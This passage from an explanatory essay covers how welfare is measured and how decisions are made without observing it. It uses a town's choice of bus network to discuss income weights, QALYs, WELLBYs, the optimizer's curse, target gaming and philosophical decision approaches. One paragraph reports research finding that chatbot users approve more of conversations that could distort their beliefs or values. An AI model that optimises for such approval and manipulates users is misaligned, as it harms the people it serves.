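after adjusting incomes for the size of the household. The exponent describes how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. With an exponent of 1, doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra pound to them. With 1.3, it cuts the value by 59 percent. If the national median is £30,000 and we treat each resident as a group, the choice of exponent decides who gets the stop.

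| Exponent | Where it comes from | Cleaner's £2 counts as | Lawyer's £8 counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No weights | £2.00 | £8.00 |
| 1.0 | UK guidance on discounting | £4.00 | £4.00 |
| 1.3 | UK income weights | £4.92 | £3.25 |
| 1.4 | US guidance of 2023 | £5.28 | £3.03 |

The second row comes from the UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance: discounting*, which uses 1.0 for essentially the same quantity when comparing people today with richer people in the future. The British government therefore has two official figures for how quickly extra money becomes less valuable as people get richer, and the cleaner and the lawyer tie under one of them.

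The figure of 1.3 is an estimate from a review of international evidence. But to use it as a weight, officials have to assume that people with equal incomes benefit equally from an extra pound, which Robbins accepted only as a convenient assumption. The weights are optional, and officials who use them must show the unweighted figures next to the weighted ones.

In November 2023, the US Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal regulations, revised its guidance, Circular A-4, to recommend income weights with an exponent of 1.4. Agencies still had to report totals without these weights. The circular called those totals "traditionally weighted" (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*), which is a fair description because counting every dollar equally is also a choice of weights. The White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025)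 then ordered the office to revoke the circular. The office did so in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, which asks agencies to describe separately who gains and who loses. In April, the office's director also restored the 1992 version of the guidance on federal programmes (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

Officials can also avoid favouring the rich by putting the same price on a benefit for everybody. When a British road scheme reduces the risk of death, they value the reduction at a national average, so a rich district doesn't get a crash barrier before a poor one just because its residents would pay more for it. But a poor district may then get a barrier when its residents would rather have had the money.

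### Years of healthy life

Health services often count quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1, a year in a state valued at 60% of full health counts as 0.6, and being dead counts as 0.

Someone has to decide which states of health are worth 0.6. The EQ-5D-5L, a widely used questionnaire, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety or depression, with five possible answers each, so it can describe 5⁵ = 3,125 states. Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan and colleagues (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, interviewed 1,200 British adults about 102 of these states and used a statistical model to estimate the values of the rest. They asked how many years of life people would give up to avoid poor health, as researchers had asked the Dutch patients with spinal injuries. Each person valued ten states, in interviews held in 2023, according to a summary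 by ISPOR, a society for health economics. The worst state had a value of −0.567, meaning that people on average thought it worse than being dead.

The values for a country of nearly 70 million people are therefore based on at most 12,000 answers. Officials then apply the average to everyone, which is a bigger problem than the sample size. If half the public would give up four years out of ten to escape a certain pain and the other half would give up none, the average value is 0.8, which is wrong for both halves. Most of the people interviewed were also imagining the health states, not living in them, and healthy people tend to expect disability to be worse than disabled people say it is.

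The values strongly affect which treatments look worthwhile. NICE, which advises the English health service on which medicines to fund, previously used values from the 1990s. It confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new ones, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), written for the drug industry's trade association.

Before the switch, NICE commissioned a recalculation of 39 past decisions. The median cost per QALY fell by 12 percent for cancer medicines. It rose by 59 percent for medicines that treated other conditions, such as migraine and psoriasis, without extending life.

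Changing the values assigned to health states can raise the measured benefit of one drug and lower that of another, even though neither drug's effect on patients has changed. Suppose new values raise a year with some illness from 0.5 to 0.6 and leave a year with mild symptoms at 0.8. A drug that gives a patient one more year with the illness now gains 0.6 QALYs instead of 0.5, while a drug that reduces the illness to mild symptoms for a year gains 0.2 instead of 0.3.

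NICE now uses a limit of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY gained. A medicine that cost £20,000 per QALY would have been well below that, but a 59 percent rise would take it to almost £32,000. NICE warns that the 59 percent figure comes from only 11 estimates, and that most of the medicines had very small gains, so a small price cut could offset the rise. It doesn't expect many patients to lose access, but the trade association, whose members sell the medicines, thinks some could.

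Adding up QALYs is also difficult when a policy affects how many people will exist. Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that the impossibility theorems of population ethics apply to QALYs. For example, anyone who simply maximises total welfare must prefer a vast population with lives barely worth living to a smaller, very happy one. This problem might arise for a policy on fertility treatment, though hardly for a bus network.

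### Points of life satisfaction

A bus network affects much more than health, so the council might prefer a broader measure. A wellbeing year, or WELLBY, is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. The UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices (range £10,000 to £16,000). Parkes, a researcher at the London School of Economics, puts the same value at £15,920 in 2024 prices. The guidance dates from 2021. When an MP asked in June 2026 whether it would be updated, the Chancellor announced no revision (Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026)).

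If a policy raises someone's life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, officials count a benefit of £2,600 a year (0.2 × £13,000). A point counts the same whatever a person's income, so this measure doesn't favour richer people. But officials assume that a rise from 3 to 4 is as large an improvement as a rise from 7 to 8, and that a point means the same amount of welfare for everyone. As the evidence on rating scales showed, these assumptions are too rough to give precise estimates of changes in welfare.

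The WELLBY's price also depends on the other proxies. The UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal: background paper* explains that officials set the bottom of the range to be consistent with the value of a QALY and took the top from research on what people would pay for greater life satisfaction. If those figures are wrong, the WELLBY's price probably is too. An error in the price doesn't matter when the council compares two networks that cost the same, because it can compare the points directly.

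Researchers for Anglian Water, an English water company, compared the life satisfaction of customers after floods with that of customers who hadn't been flooded. Converting the difference into money using WELLBYs gave a cost of £145,220 per property for sewage flooding inside a home, while people's stated willingness to pay gave £101,500. For sewage flooding outside, the figures were £16,375 and £7,200. The UK government suggests that the gap may arise because the WELLBY figures are based on floods that happened, while the willingness-to-pay figures are based on questions about reducing a hypothetical risk. It doesn't expect the two methods to agree in general, since people may want things that don't make them more satisfied with their lives.

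### The two networks again

The bus example shows how such a disagreement can change a decision. Suppose the town is in Britain and the council has estimated how much switching to the new network would be worth to each rider, in pounds a year, and how it would affect their life satisfaction. The figures are invented.

| Residents | Number | Willingness to pay, each | Life satisfaction, each |
|---|---|---|---|
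| Riders near the busy roads | 12,000 | +£100 | +0.02 |
| Riders on streets that lose their bus | 3,000 | −£150 | −0.10 |
| Everyone else | 35,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole town | 50,000 | +£750,000 | −60 points |

The new network is better by £750,000 a year when measured by willingness to pay, but the old one is better by 60 WELLBYs a year, or £780,000 at the official price, when measured by life satisfaction.

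Part of the reason could be that the people who lose their bus are poorer. If the riders near the busy roads have the national median income and the others have half of it, the UK weights raise the losses from £450,000 to about £1,108,000. The new network is still ahead by £92,000, so the rest of the disagreement must have another cause. Perhaps riders don't foresee how much they would miss the bus, or they do but care more about other things than about life satisfaction.

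The life-satisfaction result is also fragile. If riders near the busy roads gained 0.03 points each instead of 0.02, the new network would be better by 60 points. The council could hardly tell a gain of 0.02 from one of 0.03. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, even an average of 12,000 answers has a typical error of about 0.018. British officials consider life satisfaction a poor measure of such small changes and recommend it for events that noticeably alter someone's life, such as floods. Losing a bus service may qualify, but a shorter wait probably doesn't.

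### Why the best-looking option disappoints

So far the council has compared only two networks. If it uses a proxy to choose from a long list, it will tend to overrate the one it picks, even if the proxy is right on average. The same would happen with a language model's estimates.

Suppose planners draw up 100 networks. Their true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The council's estimate of each one is its true value plus a random error drawn from the same bell curve. The estimates are more spread out than the true values, with a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41.

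The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The estimates have a standard deviation of about 1.41, so the network that looks best has an estimate of about 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5. Since values and errors are equally spread, on average half of this is true value and half is error, and the council gets a network worth about 1.8 instead of the 3.5 it expects.

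Choosing the network with the highest estimate was still worthwhile, because a network picked at random would be worth 0 on average, and even the best one only about 2.5. Each estimate was as likely to be too low as too high, but by picking the highest, the council probably picked a network it had overestimated. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

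The correction is to shrink each estimate towards the average:

corrected estimate = average + k × (estimate − average),

where k = (variance of true values) / (variance of true values + variance of errors).

Here k is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so an estimate of 3.5 becomes about 1.8. If every estimate is equally uncertain, shrinking changes how much the council should expect from the top network, but not which network that is. If some estimates are less certain than others, shrinking can also change which network comes first. Suppose one network scores 3 with an error of standard deviation 2, and another scores 1.5 with an error of standard deviation 0.5. Their values of k are 1/5 and 4/5, so the corrected estimates are 0.6 and 1.2, and the second network is the better choice.

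To apply the formula, the council needs to know how much the networks truly differ and how large its errors are. It could estimate both by surveying two separate random samples about all 100 networks. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, then k is about 0.5. The formula also assumes that the council had no reason beforehand to expect more from one network than from another, and it depends on the bell curves. If a few estimates contain enormous errors, the top estimate may be almost entirely luck and need much more shrinking.

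This check would not detect an error that both samples share. Willingness to pay consistently overstates the value of networks that serve rich streets, so two surveys would give similar results and the council would mistake the bias for true value.

Because forecasters tend to be too optimistic, the UK government tells officials to lower benefit estimates and raise cost estimates according to how far similar past projects missed their forecasts. If those projects were also chosen because they looked best, their average shortfall will include some of the effect of selection. But a standard percentage cut reduces careful estimates and wild guesses by the same proportion, whereas shrinking reduces the guesses more.

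### When people work to the measure

The optimizer's curse would happen even if the planners and bus companies had never heard of the council's scores. A separate problem arises when people know how others will judge them and change what they do in response.

In the early 2000s, the British government set English ambulance services a target of reaching 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Public management scholars Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described the results in 2006. In one service, the number of recorded response times spiked just below eight minutes and dropped sharply after that. There was evidence that about a third of services had "corrected" times to bring them under the limit. The share of calls classed as life-threatening also ranged from fewer than 10 percent in some services to more than 50 percent in others. Reported performance improved a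 great deal, but nobody could tell how much sooner patients were getting help.

Shrinking the scores would not have fixed this, because the errors were not random. They were largest where a service had the most to gain from them. Measuring again helps to tell luck from altered records. A network that came first by luck will usually score lower in a new survey of the same kind, but if an ambulance service is altering its records, next month's will look just as good. An inspector would need evidence that the service doesn't control, such as the time on a patient's phone.

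A town that paid its bus company for punctuality could have a similar problem. The company could add ten spare minutes to every timetable. Its buses would then be on time more often, but every journey would take as long as before, or longer.

### What AI companies have measured

Chatbot companies have begun to publish figures about their users' well-being. Most of these figures come from the text of conversations, because companies have millions of them and rarely ask users how they are.

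In an experiment published in March 2025 by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks and answered questions about loneliness, contact with other people and dependence on the chatbot. People who used it more each day were lonelier and socialised less. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to spend, so the link may exist because lonely people chose to use it more.

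In June 2025, Anthropic reported that 2.9 percent of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, were about emotional support, advice or companionship. People expressed slightly more positive feelings at the end of these conversations than at the start, but Anthropic pointed out that this doesn't show whether anyone felt better afterwards.

In October 2025, OpenAI looked for signs of acute distress in ChatGPT conversations. It estimated that about 0.07 percent of users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users that month, so 0.15 percent is about 1.2 million people.

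In a study published in January 2026, Anthropic searched about 1.5 million conversations for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead someone to act against their own values. The potential for this was severe in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more of this potential, so a company that relied on ratings, like one that relies on clicks, could encourage the kind of exchange it wants to prevent.

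These figures are based on what people typed, which may not reflect how they felt. Someone in despair may ask only for a recipe, and someone who writes about suicide may be working on a novel. We also can't tell from the figures whether users would have been better or worse off without the chatbot.

When a harm is this rare, even a good detector gives misleading totals. Suppose 1,000 of a million users are in crisis, and a detector flags 90 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 900 people who are in crisis and 9,990 who are not. Only about 8 percent of the flags are right, and a company that counted flags would report about eleven times the true number of people in crisis.

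A company that knows its error rates can correct the total. It subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share of users flagged, and divides by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate:

(0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001,

which is the true rate. But the correction works only if the company knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. If it is really 1.05 percent and the company believes it is 1 percent, the corrected figure comes out 56 percent too high. If it is really 0.95 percent, the figure is less than half the truth. A small update to the detector could therefore look like a large change in users' mental health. OpenAI itself warned that, with conversations this rare, small differences in method can change the numbers considerably.

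People can check the flagged conversations by hand and remove most of the false alarms. The missed cases are harder to count. In the example, the program misses 100 people among the 989,110 it doesn't flag, so a company that checked 10,000 of them at random would expect to find about one.

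## How should one decide when welfare cannot be observed?

The council must choose a bus network for next year, even though the network people would pay more for scored lower on reported satisfaction. Philosophers and economists have proposed several ways to decide without observing welfare. This section compares five of them because each gives up something different.

### Judging by one standard and deciding by another

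A utilitarian can admit that nobody can add up the welfare of 50,000 people and still hold that the network with the higher total is better. In *Act-utilitarianism*, Bales (1971) argued that critics who reject the theory because it is hard to apply overlook the difference between an account of what makes an act right and a procedure for finding the right act. The account can be correct even if nobody can use it as a procedure.

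Railton (1984) holds that the right act is whichever available act would in fact do the most good, but that people who want to do good shouldn't always calculate which act that is. A bus driver who sees a passenger collapse should stop and call an ambulance, because working out the consequences would take too long. A timid employee who thinks carefully about whether to ask for a raise will lose his nerve. And someone who always calculated would first have to calculate how long to spend calculating, and before that how long to spend on that question, and so on without end.

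Railton recommends forming good habits instead, even though they will sometimes lead to the wrong act. In his example, Juan pays for an extra trip to see his wife, who is feeling low, although he knows the money would do more good if he donated it to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton thinks Juan acts wrongly, but Juan may still be right to be the kind of man who makes the trip, since a less devoted Juan might become cynical and do less good over his life.

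The council could likewise keep total welfare as its standard but decide by rules, such as always making sure that every hospital has a bus. Hooker argues in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that consequentialists should decide mostly by rules, and Goodin made a similar argument about governments.

Railton calls the question of which rules to adopt empirical, though not easy. To answer it directly, the council would have to compare how well off people are under different rules, but its original problem was that it couldn't measure this.

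A criminal trial shows how a standard can be useful even when nobody can directly check whether it has been met. A guilty verdict is correct only if the accused committed the crime. Jurors can't go back and see what happened, so they follow rules of evidence. DNA tests have sometimes shown years later that a confident eyewitness was wrong, and courts can use such discoveries to improve their rules.

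The council has no definitive test for total welfare, but some comparisons are easy. If everybody gains from a change, or a few people lose a little and thousands gain a lot, the council can call it an improvement with only a rough idea of how to weigh one person's welfare against another's. It can reject a rule that gets these easy cases wrong. It still has to hope that a rule that gets them right will also work in hard cases, such as the choice between the two networks.

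It is even harder to hold anyone to account by such a standard. If a councillor closes a route and insists that total welfare has risen, nobody can prove her wrong. Residents can check whether she followed the agreed rules, visited the people who lost their stop and published her estimates, but then they are judging her by the procedure rather than by total welfare.

Some philosophers think a moral theory can be true only if people could always announce it publicly without violating it. Railton disagrees. He imagines a demon who punishes humanity terribly unless everyone follows Kant's ethics. Consequentialists would then have good reason to become Kantians, and perhaps to erase their own theory from human memory, but he thinks consequentialism would still be true. His point about truth is fair, but a council has a reason to be open about its standard that people in the demon example lack,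 because residents can't argue with a standard the council keeps to itself.

Bales and Railton therefore give a good answer to anyone who thinks a standard must be false if we can't measure it, but they don't tell the council which network to run.

### Equal shares when nobody knows who gains most

In *The Economics of Control* (1944), the economist Abba Lerner argued that ignorance about welfare is a reason to divide income equally. Suppose the council has 100 units of income to share between Ann and Ben. One of them gets a utility of 2√x from x units and the other gets √x, where utility means welfare measured on the same scale for both. The council doesn't know which of them gets 2√x.

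| Ann's share and Ben's share | Total if Ann gets 2√x | Total if Ben gets 2√x | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 21.2 | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| 80 and 20 | 22.4 | 17.9 | 20.1 |
| 100 and 0 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

If each is equally likely to be the one who gets 2√x, then giving either of them x units produces 1.5√x on average. The expected total is

1.5 × (√x + √(100 − x)),

which is highest when x is 50. Each extra unit adds less than the one before, so moving a unit from the larger share to the smaller one adds more than it takes away.

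If the council knows that Ann gets 2√x, the best split is 80 to 20. Compared with equal shares, that split raises the total by only 1.1 if the council is right about Ann, and lowers it by 3.3 if it is wrong. The council would have to be at least 74 percent sure about Ann for an 80 to 20 split to do better than equal shares on average. With weaker evidence, it should stay closer to equal shares. If it is 60 percent sure, the best split is about 57 to 43, but this raises the expected total by only 0.05.

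Milton Friedman (1947), in *Lerner on the Economics of Control*, found five assumptions behind the argument:

- we can compare different people's satisfactions and add them up;
- each person's satisfaction depends only on her own income;
- when incomes are unequal, the people who get more are no better at enjoying income than anyone else;
- an extra unit of income adds less satisfaction the more someone already has;
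- the total income doesn't depend on how we divide it.

Lerner knew that the last assumption was false. People may work less if they get an equal share whatever they do, so he accepted the need to balance equality against incentives.

Friedman showed that the third assumption can replace Lerner's appeal to equal probabilities. People can be grouped by their capacity to enjoy income, even though nobody knows who belongs in which group. If income is unrelated to capacity, every group has the same average income. Within a group, everyone gets the same satisfaction from the same income, so its total satisfaction is highest when its members have equal incomes. Because the groups' averages are the same, everyone then has the same income.

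Friedman then argued that the same reasoning could justify extreme inequality. He thought the idea of a capacity for satisfaction was meaningless unless we could at least imagine measuring it. He therefore imagined that someone had found a way to do so, and had discovered a hundred Americans who were such efficient "pleasure machines" that maximizing total satisfaction would mean giving each of them ten thousand times the income of the next most efficient person. Friedman doubted that Lerner would accept this. He concluded that equality was a more fundamental aim than total satisfaction.

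This is a serious problem for anyone who wants equality for its own sake. Suppose Ben gets only √x because he has a disability that makes everything harder to enjoy. Once the council learns this, it maximises the total by giving him 20 units and Ann 80. Ben would have had less welfare than Ann even with an equal share, and now he gets a smaller share too. Sen used a similar case to argue against adding up utilities. A disabled person may gain more from extra money than others do, for example if it buys a wheelchair, and then maximising the total would favour him, but this isn't guaranteed.

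Other critics attacked the probabilities. Stigler (1945), another economist who reviewed the book, thought Lerner's case for equality rested partly on "a dubious probability theory". The economist Ian Little objected that "from complete ignorance nothing but complete ignorance can follow". If the council has no idea who is who, it has no more reason to put the chance at 50 percent than at 10 or 90.

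*Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity* (Stewart, 2021) describes two ways Sen extended the argument. First, the council doesn't have to add up utilities. It can use any measure of the town's welfare that rises when people are better off, treats everyone alike and doesn't favour inequality, so a council that gives extra weight to the worse-off also chooses equal shares. Second, the council doesn't need probabilities if it chooses the division whose worst possible result is best. Equal shares never give less than 21.2, while an 80 to 20 split may give only 17.9. This second version requires that any person could have any of the possible utilities.

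Looking only at the worst case can be far too cautious. It would lead someone to turn down a gamble with a 99% chance of a fortune and a 1% chance of almost nothing, and instead take a sure payment only slightly larger than the gamble's worst payoff.

Stewart tested how far ignorance still supports equal shares if complete ignorance means ruling out no probability at all. In one example, two people share $100. One has a utility of x and the other √x, but we don't know which person has which. Equal shares give a total utility of about 57.1 either way. A split of $99.75 to $0.25 gives 100.25 if the larger share goes to the person with utility x, and 10.24 if it doesn't. A cautious rule favours equal shares, an optimistic one favours the unequal split, and several others allow both. So ignorance supports equal shares only if we also decide to be cautious.

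The argument applies poorly to the bus network, because bus service doesn't always have diminishing returns. One bus every three hours on each of six streets may be useful to almost nobody, while the same buses on one street could come every half hour. The council can also find out who has no car, so it isn't completely ignorant of who needs the buses. Equal shares make more sense for something like a fund to compensate people who lose their stop, because the council can divide money as finely as it likes.

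### Counting goods instead of welfare

The council could also judge the networks by something everyone can see. The philosopher John Rawls proposed comparing people by their social primary goods, which are liberty and opportunity, income and wealth, and the bases of self-respect. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he held that everyone should have equal amounts unless an unequal distribution benefits the people who have least. Munger points out that this avoids comparing people's welfare directly. List notes that comparing incomes or access to health care raises only practical difficulties, and that such a standard also escapes Arrow's impossibility theorem.

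Scanlon defended the related idea that the strength of a person's claim to help depends on how urgent the need is, not just on how much they want the help. People might be willing to go without a decent diet to build a monument to their god, but it doesn't follow that they have as strong a claim to help with the monument as with getting enough to eat, because food is more urgent. In the town, a man who needs to reach a dialysis clinic has a stronger claim to a bus than a man who wants just as badly to reach the racecourse.

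The council could therefore rank destinations by urgency and count how many residents can reach each one. But it would have to choose the ranking, and residents may well disagree about how urgent it is to reach a mosque or a mother's grave. In *Preference and urgency* (1975), Scanlon worried that the reasons for using an objective standard instead of people's own preferences were inconclusive and possibly circular. For example, we may justify calling medical care urgent by saying it matters more, then justify that claim by saying it is urgent.

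Giving people the same goods can also leave them with very unequal lives. Sen (1979) pointed out in *Equality of What?* that people's needs vary with their health, their body size, the climate and where they live, and that a disabled person may need extra things to get around. If every resident gets £40 a month for travel, someone who can board a bus at £2 a trip can make 20 trips, while someone who needs an adapted taxi at £10 a trip can make four.

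Sen criticized primary goods as only means to freedom. The philosopher Bernard Williams replied in the London Review of Books that this can hardly be true of every primary good, since freedom is itself on Rawls's list. The reply helps Rawls, but if freedom includes being able to get to work, the council still has to measure capabilities.

Giving priority to the people who have least also ignores how many others lose. Limiting the priority to changes that affect only two people does not avoid this problem. Suppose one woman is at 1 on some index of goods and everyone else is at 10. One change raises her to 1.1 and lowers a neighbour to 5, which the limited rule approves because she has less than he does. The next raises her to 1.2 and lowers a second neighbour to 5. After twenty such changes, she is at 3 and twenty people have lost 5 each. If each change was an improvement, the whole series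 was too, despite these losses. Sen proved a general result of this kind for levels of welfare.

Rawls meant his principles for a society's basic institutions, not for decisions about bus routes. A council could still borrow his priority for the worst-off. It would then probably keep the old network if the people with the least access to jobs and doctors lived on the streets that would lose their buses, even if that meant longer waits for 12,000 other riders.

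### Leaving choices to the people affected

If each person knows her own life best, perhaps the council should stop trying to judge it. This idea is old in liberal thought and often associated with John Stuart Mill. The economist Friedrich Hayek applied it to whole economies. According to *Mr. Lerner on "The Economics of Control"* (Meade, 1945), Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* set out to reassert the usefulness of competitive prices and argued that central planning was arbitrary and a danger to freedom.

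Prices let people adjust to each other without anyone collecting information about their welfare. If fuel becomes scarce and taxi fares go up, each person gives up the rides that matter least to her, and no official has to find out which rides those are. Friedman listed passing on information as the first of five functions of prices. He quoted Lerner, a former advocate of extensive socialism, who said that without prices a planning ministry would have to follow daily changes in every factory, as well as supply and demand for everything at all possible prices.

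This works well for shoes and haircuts, since one person's choice hardly affects what others can have. Meade described four kinds of cases where consumers' choices are a worse guide:

- people can enjoy some things, such as parks, most cheaply by sharing them;
- what one person buys can please or annoy others, as when a neighbour paints his house or shows off a diamond ring;
- people may want something only out of habit, and wouldn't miss it once they got used to going without;
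- people may not know what is good for them, or may not really know what they want.

A bus network is mainly a problem of the first kind. Suppose an evening bus costs £50 to run and 40 people on a street would each pay £2 for it. Together they value it at £80, but none of them would pay £50 alone, and if someone collects money for it, each has a reason to let the others pay. Once the bus is running with empty seats, a £2 fare keeps off someone who would have paid £1, even though carrying them would cost almost nothing.

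The council could divide its bus budget among the residents and let them spend it on buses, taxis or bicycle repairs. Some would be better off, but as residents switched to taxis, buses would lose passengers and run less often. People who depended on buses would then be worse off, although nobody had chosen that result. The students who stayed on TikTok but wished it didn't exist were in a similar position. Prices also favour people with more money, as willingness to pay favoured the lawyer over the cleaner.

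Individual choice is useful for deciding how each person travels on a given transport network, but it can't replace a collective decision about which network to have.

### A fair procedure

If the council has to make a common decision and can't show that the decision is correct, it might at least decide fairly. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues for this approach to choosing which values AI systems should follow. He thinks we shouldn't try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines, because every leading theory in Western philosophy either has implausible implications or leaves too much open. Even if we became confident in one, we couldn't expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and reasoning. Building it into machines would impose it on people who reasonably disagree, and if the technology is powerful, this could become a form of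 domination.

Gabriel looks instead for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, and considers three ways to find them. One is to look for principles that people already share, even if for different reasons. He thinks human rights are promising, because both religious and secular traditions support them. But people can agree on a word and disagree about what it means. A review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines found that they were converging on five principles, including fairness and transparency, but differed substantially on how to interpret them and put them into practice. In the town, everyone may want a "fair" network but mean different things by "fair".

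The second is Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing who they will turn out to be. Someone choosing a bus network this way could use the earlier figures for pleasure. She has a 24 percent chance of being a rider who gains 2 points, a 6 percent chance of being one who loses 5, and a 70 percent chance of being unaffected. Her expected gain is therefore the town's average gain, 0.18 points. Harsanyi, who thought people behind the veil should treat every position as equally likely, would tell her to choose the new network. Someone who shared Rawls's caution would think first about the 6 percent who lose. The veil stops her from favouring herself, but she still has to decide how cautious to be and judge how bad it is to lose a bus stop.

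The third is to vote, ideally after public discussion. A vote can give a decision legitimacy that an expert's calculation lacks, because people live under rules they have endorsed. But someone has to choose the voting method and decide who may vote. If people vote on those questions too, they need a method for that vote. Gabriel accepts that this threatens a regress and that there is probably no perfect method. He suggests judging a process by several qualities, including whether it avoids arbitrary advantages, gives concrete guidance and includes everyone who is willing to cooperate. The process should also allow for the possibility that nearly everyone is morally mistaken, since people in the past accepted serious injustices as normal.

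Appeals and trial periods are practical ways to allow for mistakes. An appeal can bring out facts that no survey collected, such as a bad hip that makes a twelve-minute walk impossible. But appeals help only people who know they can appeal, and many of those accused of fraud in Michigan didn't know.

A trial period limits the damage from a wrong decision. Suppose the council is planning for the next ten years and thinks the new network is equally likely to be 10 points a year better than the old one or 15 points a year worse, on whatever measure it trusts. Switching permanently has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 150 = −25, so the council should keep the old network. But if it can try the new one for a year, learn whether it is better or worse, and switch back without further loss, the expected value is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 15 = 42.5.

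After a year the council may still misjudge which network is better. If the trial gives the right answer with probability q, its expected value is

0.5 × (100q + 10(1 − q)) − 0.5 × (15q + 150(1 − q)) = 112.5q − 70.

This is positive when q is above about 0.62, so even fairly weak evidence about welfare can make a trial worthwhile if the council can switch back. But switching costs money, and some losses are permanent. A woman who gives up her job because she can't get there won't necessarily get it back when her bus returns. A year may also be too short to show the benefits, because few people will sell a car to rely on a network that might disappear. The council should therefore decide before the trial what would count as failure. Otherwise, supporters of the new network could dismiss any bad result by saying it needs more time.

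The best objection to relying on procedure is that a fair process can produce a terrible result. Forty-nine thousand residents could vote, after a long and respectful discussion, to leave 200 disabled neighbours without any transport. We could call a process fair only if it protects certain basic interests, but identifying those interests requires a view about what matters in people's lives, and the procedure was supposed to let us decide without agreeing on one.

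### A change to the new network

None of these approaches settles which of the two original networks is better, but they lead to the same judgment about one possible change. Suppose the council takes two of the new network's eighteen buses off the busy roads and spends the money on door-to-door trips for the 200 disabled residents who would otherwise have no service. The gaps between the remaining buses grow by an eighth, so if the average wait was 5 minutes, it rises by about 38 seconds for each of the 12,000 riders. For every resident who can leave home again, 60 riders wait longer. If riders travel three times as often as these residents, there are 180 longer waits for each door-to-door trip.

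A council that judges by total welfare can conclude that the change is probably worthwhile without an exact exchange rate between gains and losses. It could also adopt a rule against leaving anyone stranded, which will seldom do much harm. Lerner's reasoning supports the change too, as long as a person's first trip each week usually matters more than a slightly shorter wait for a tenth. A standard based on urgency also favors the change, because reaching a doctor is more urgent than saving 38 seconds. The new service lets users decide which trips to take, as someone who trusts individual choice would want. People with no way to leave home would also have a strong case at any fair appeal.

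People who use different approaches will still disagree about the riders who lose a stop but could walk to another one. Someone who counts primary goods will ask whether those riders can still reach work and a doctor, while someone who relies on procedure will want a vote and a trial year. The council may have to decide which approach to use before it can choose a network.
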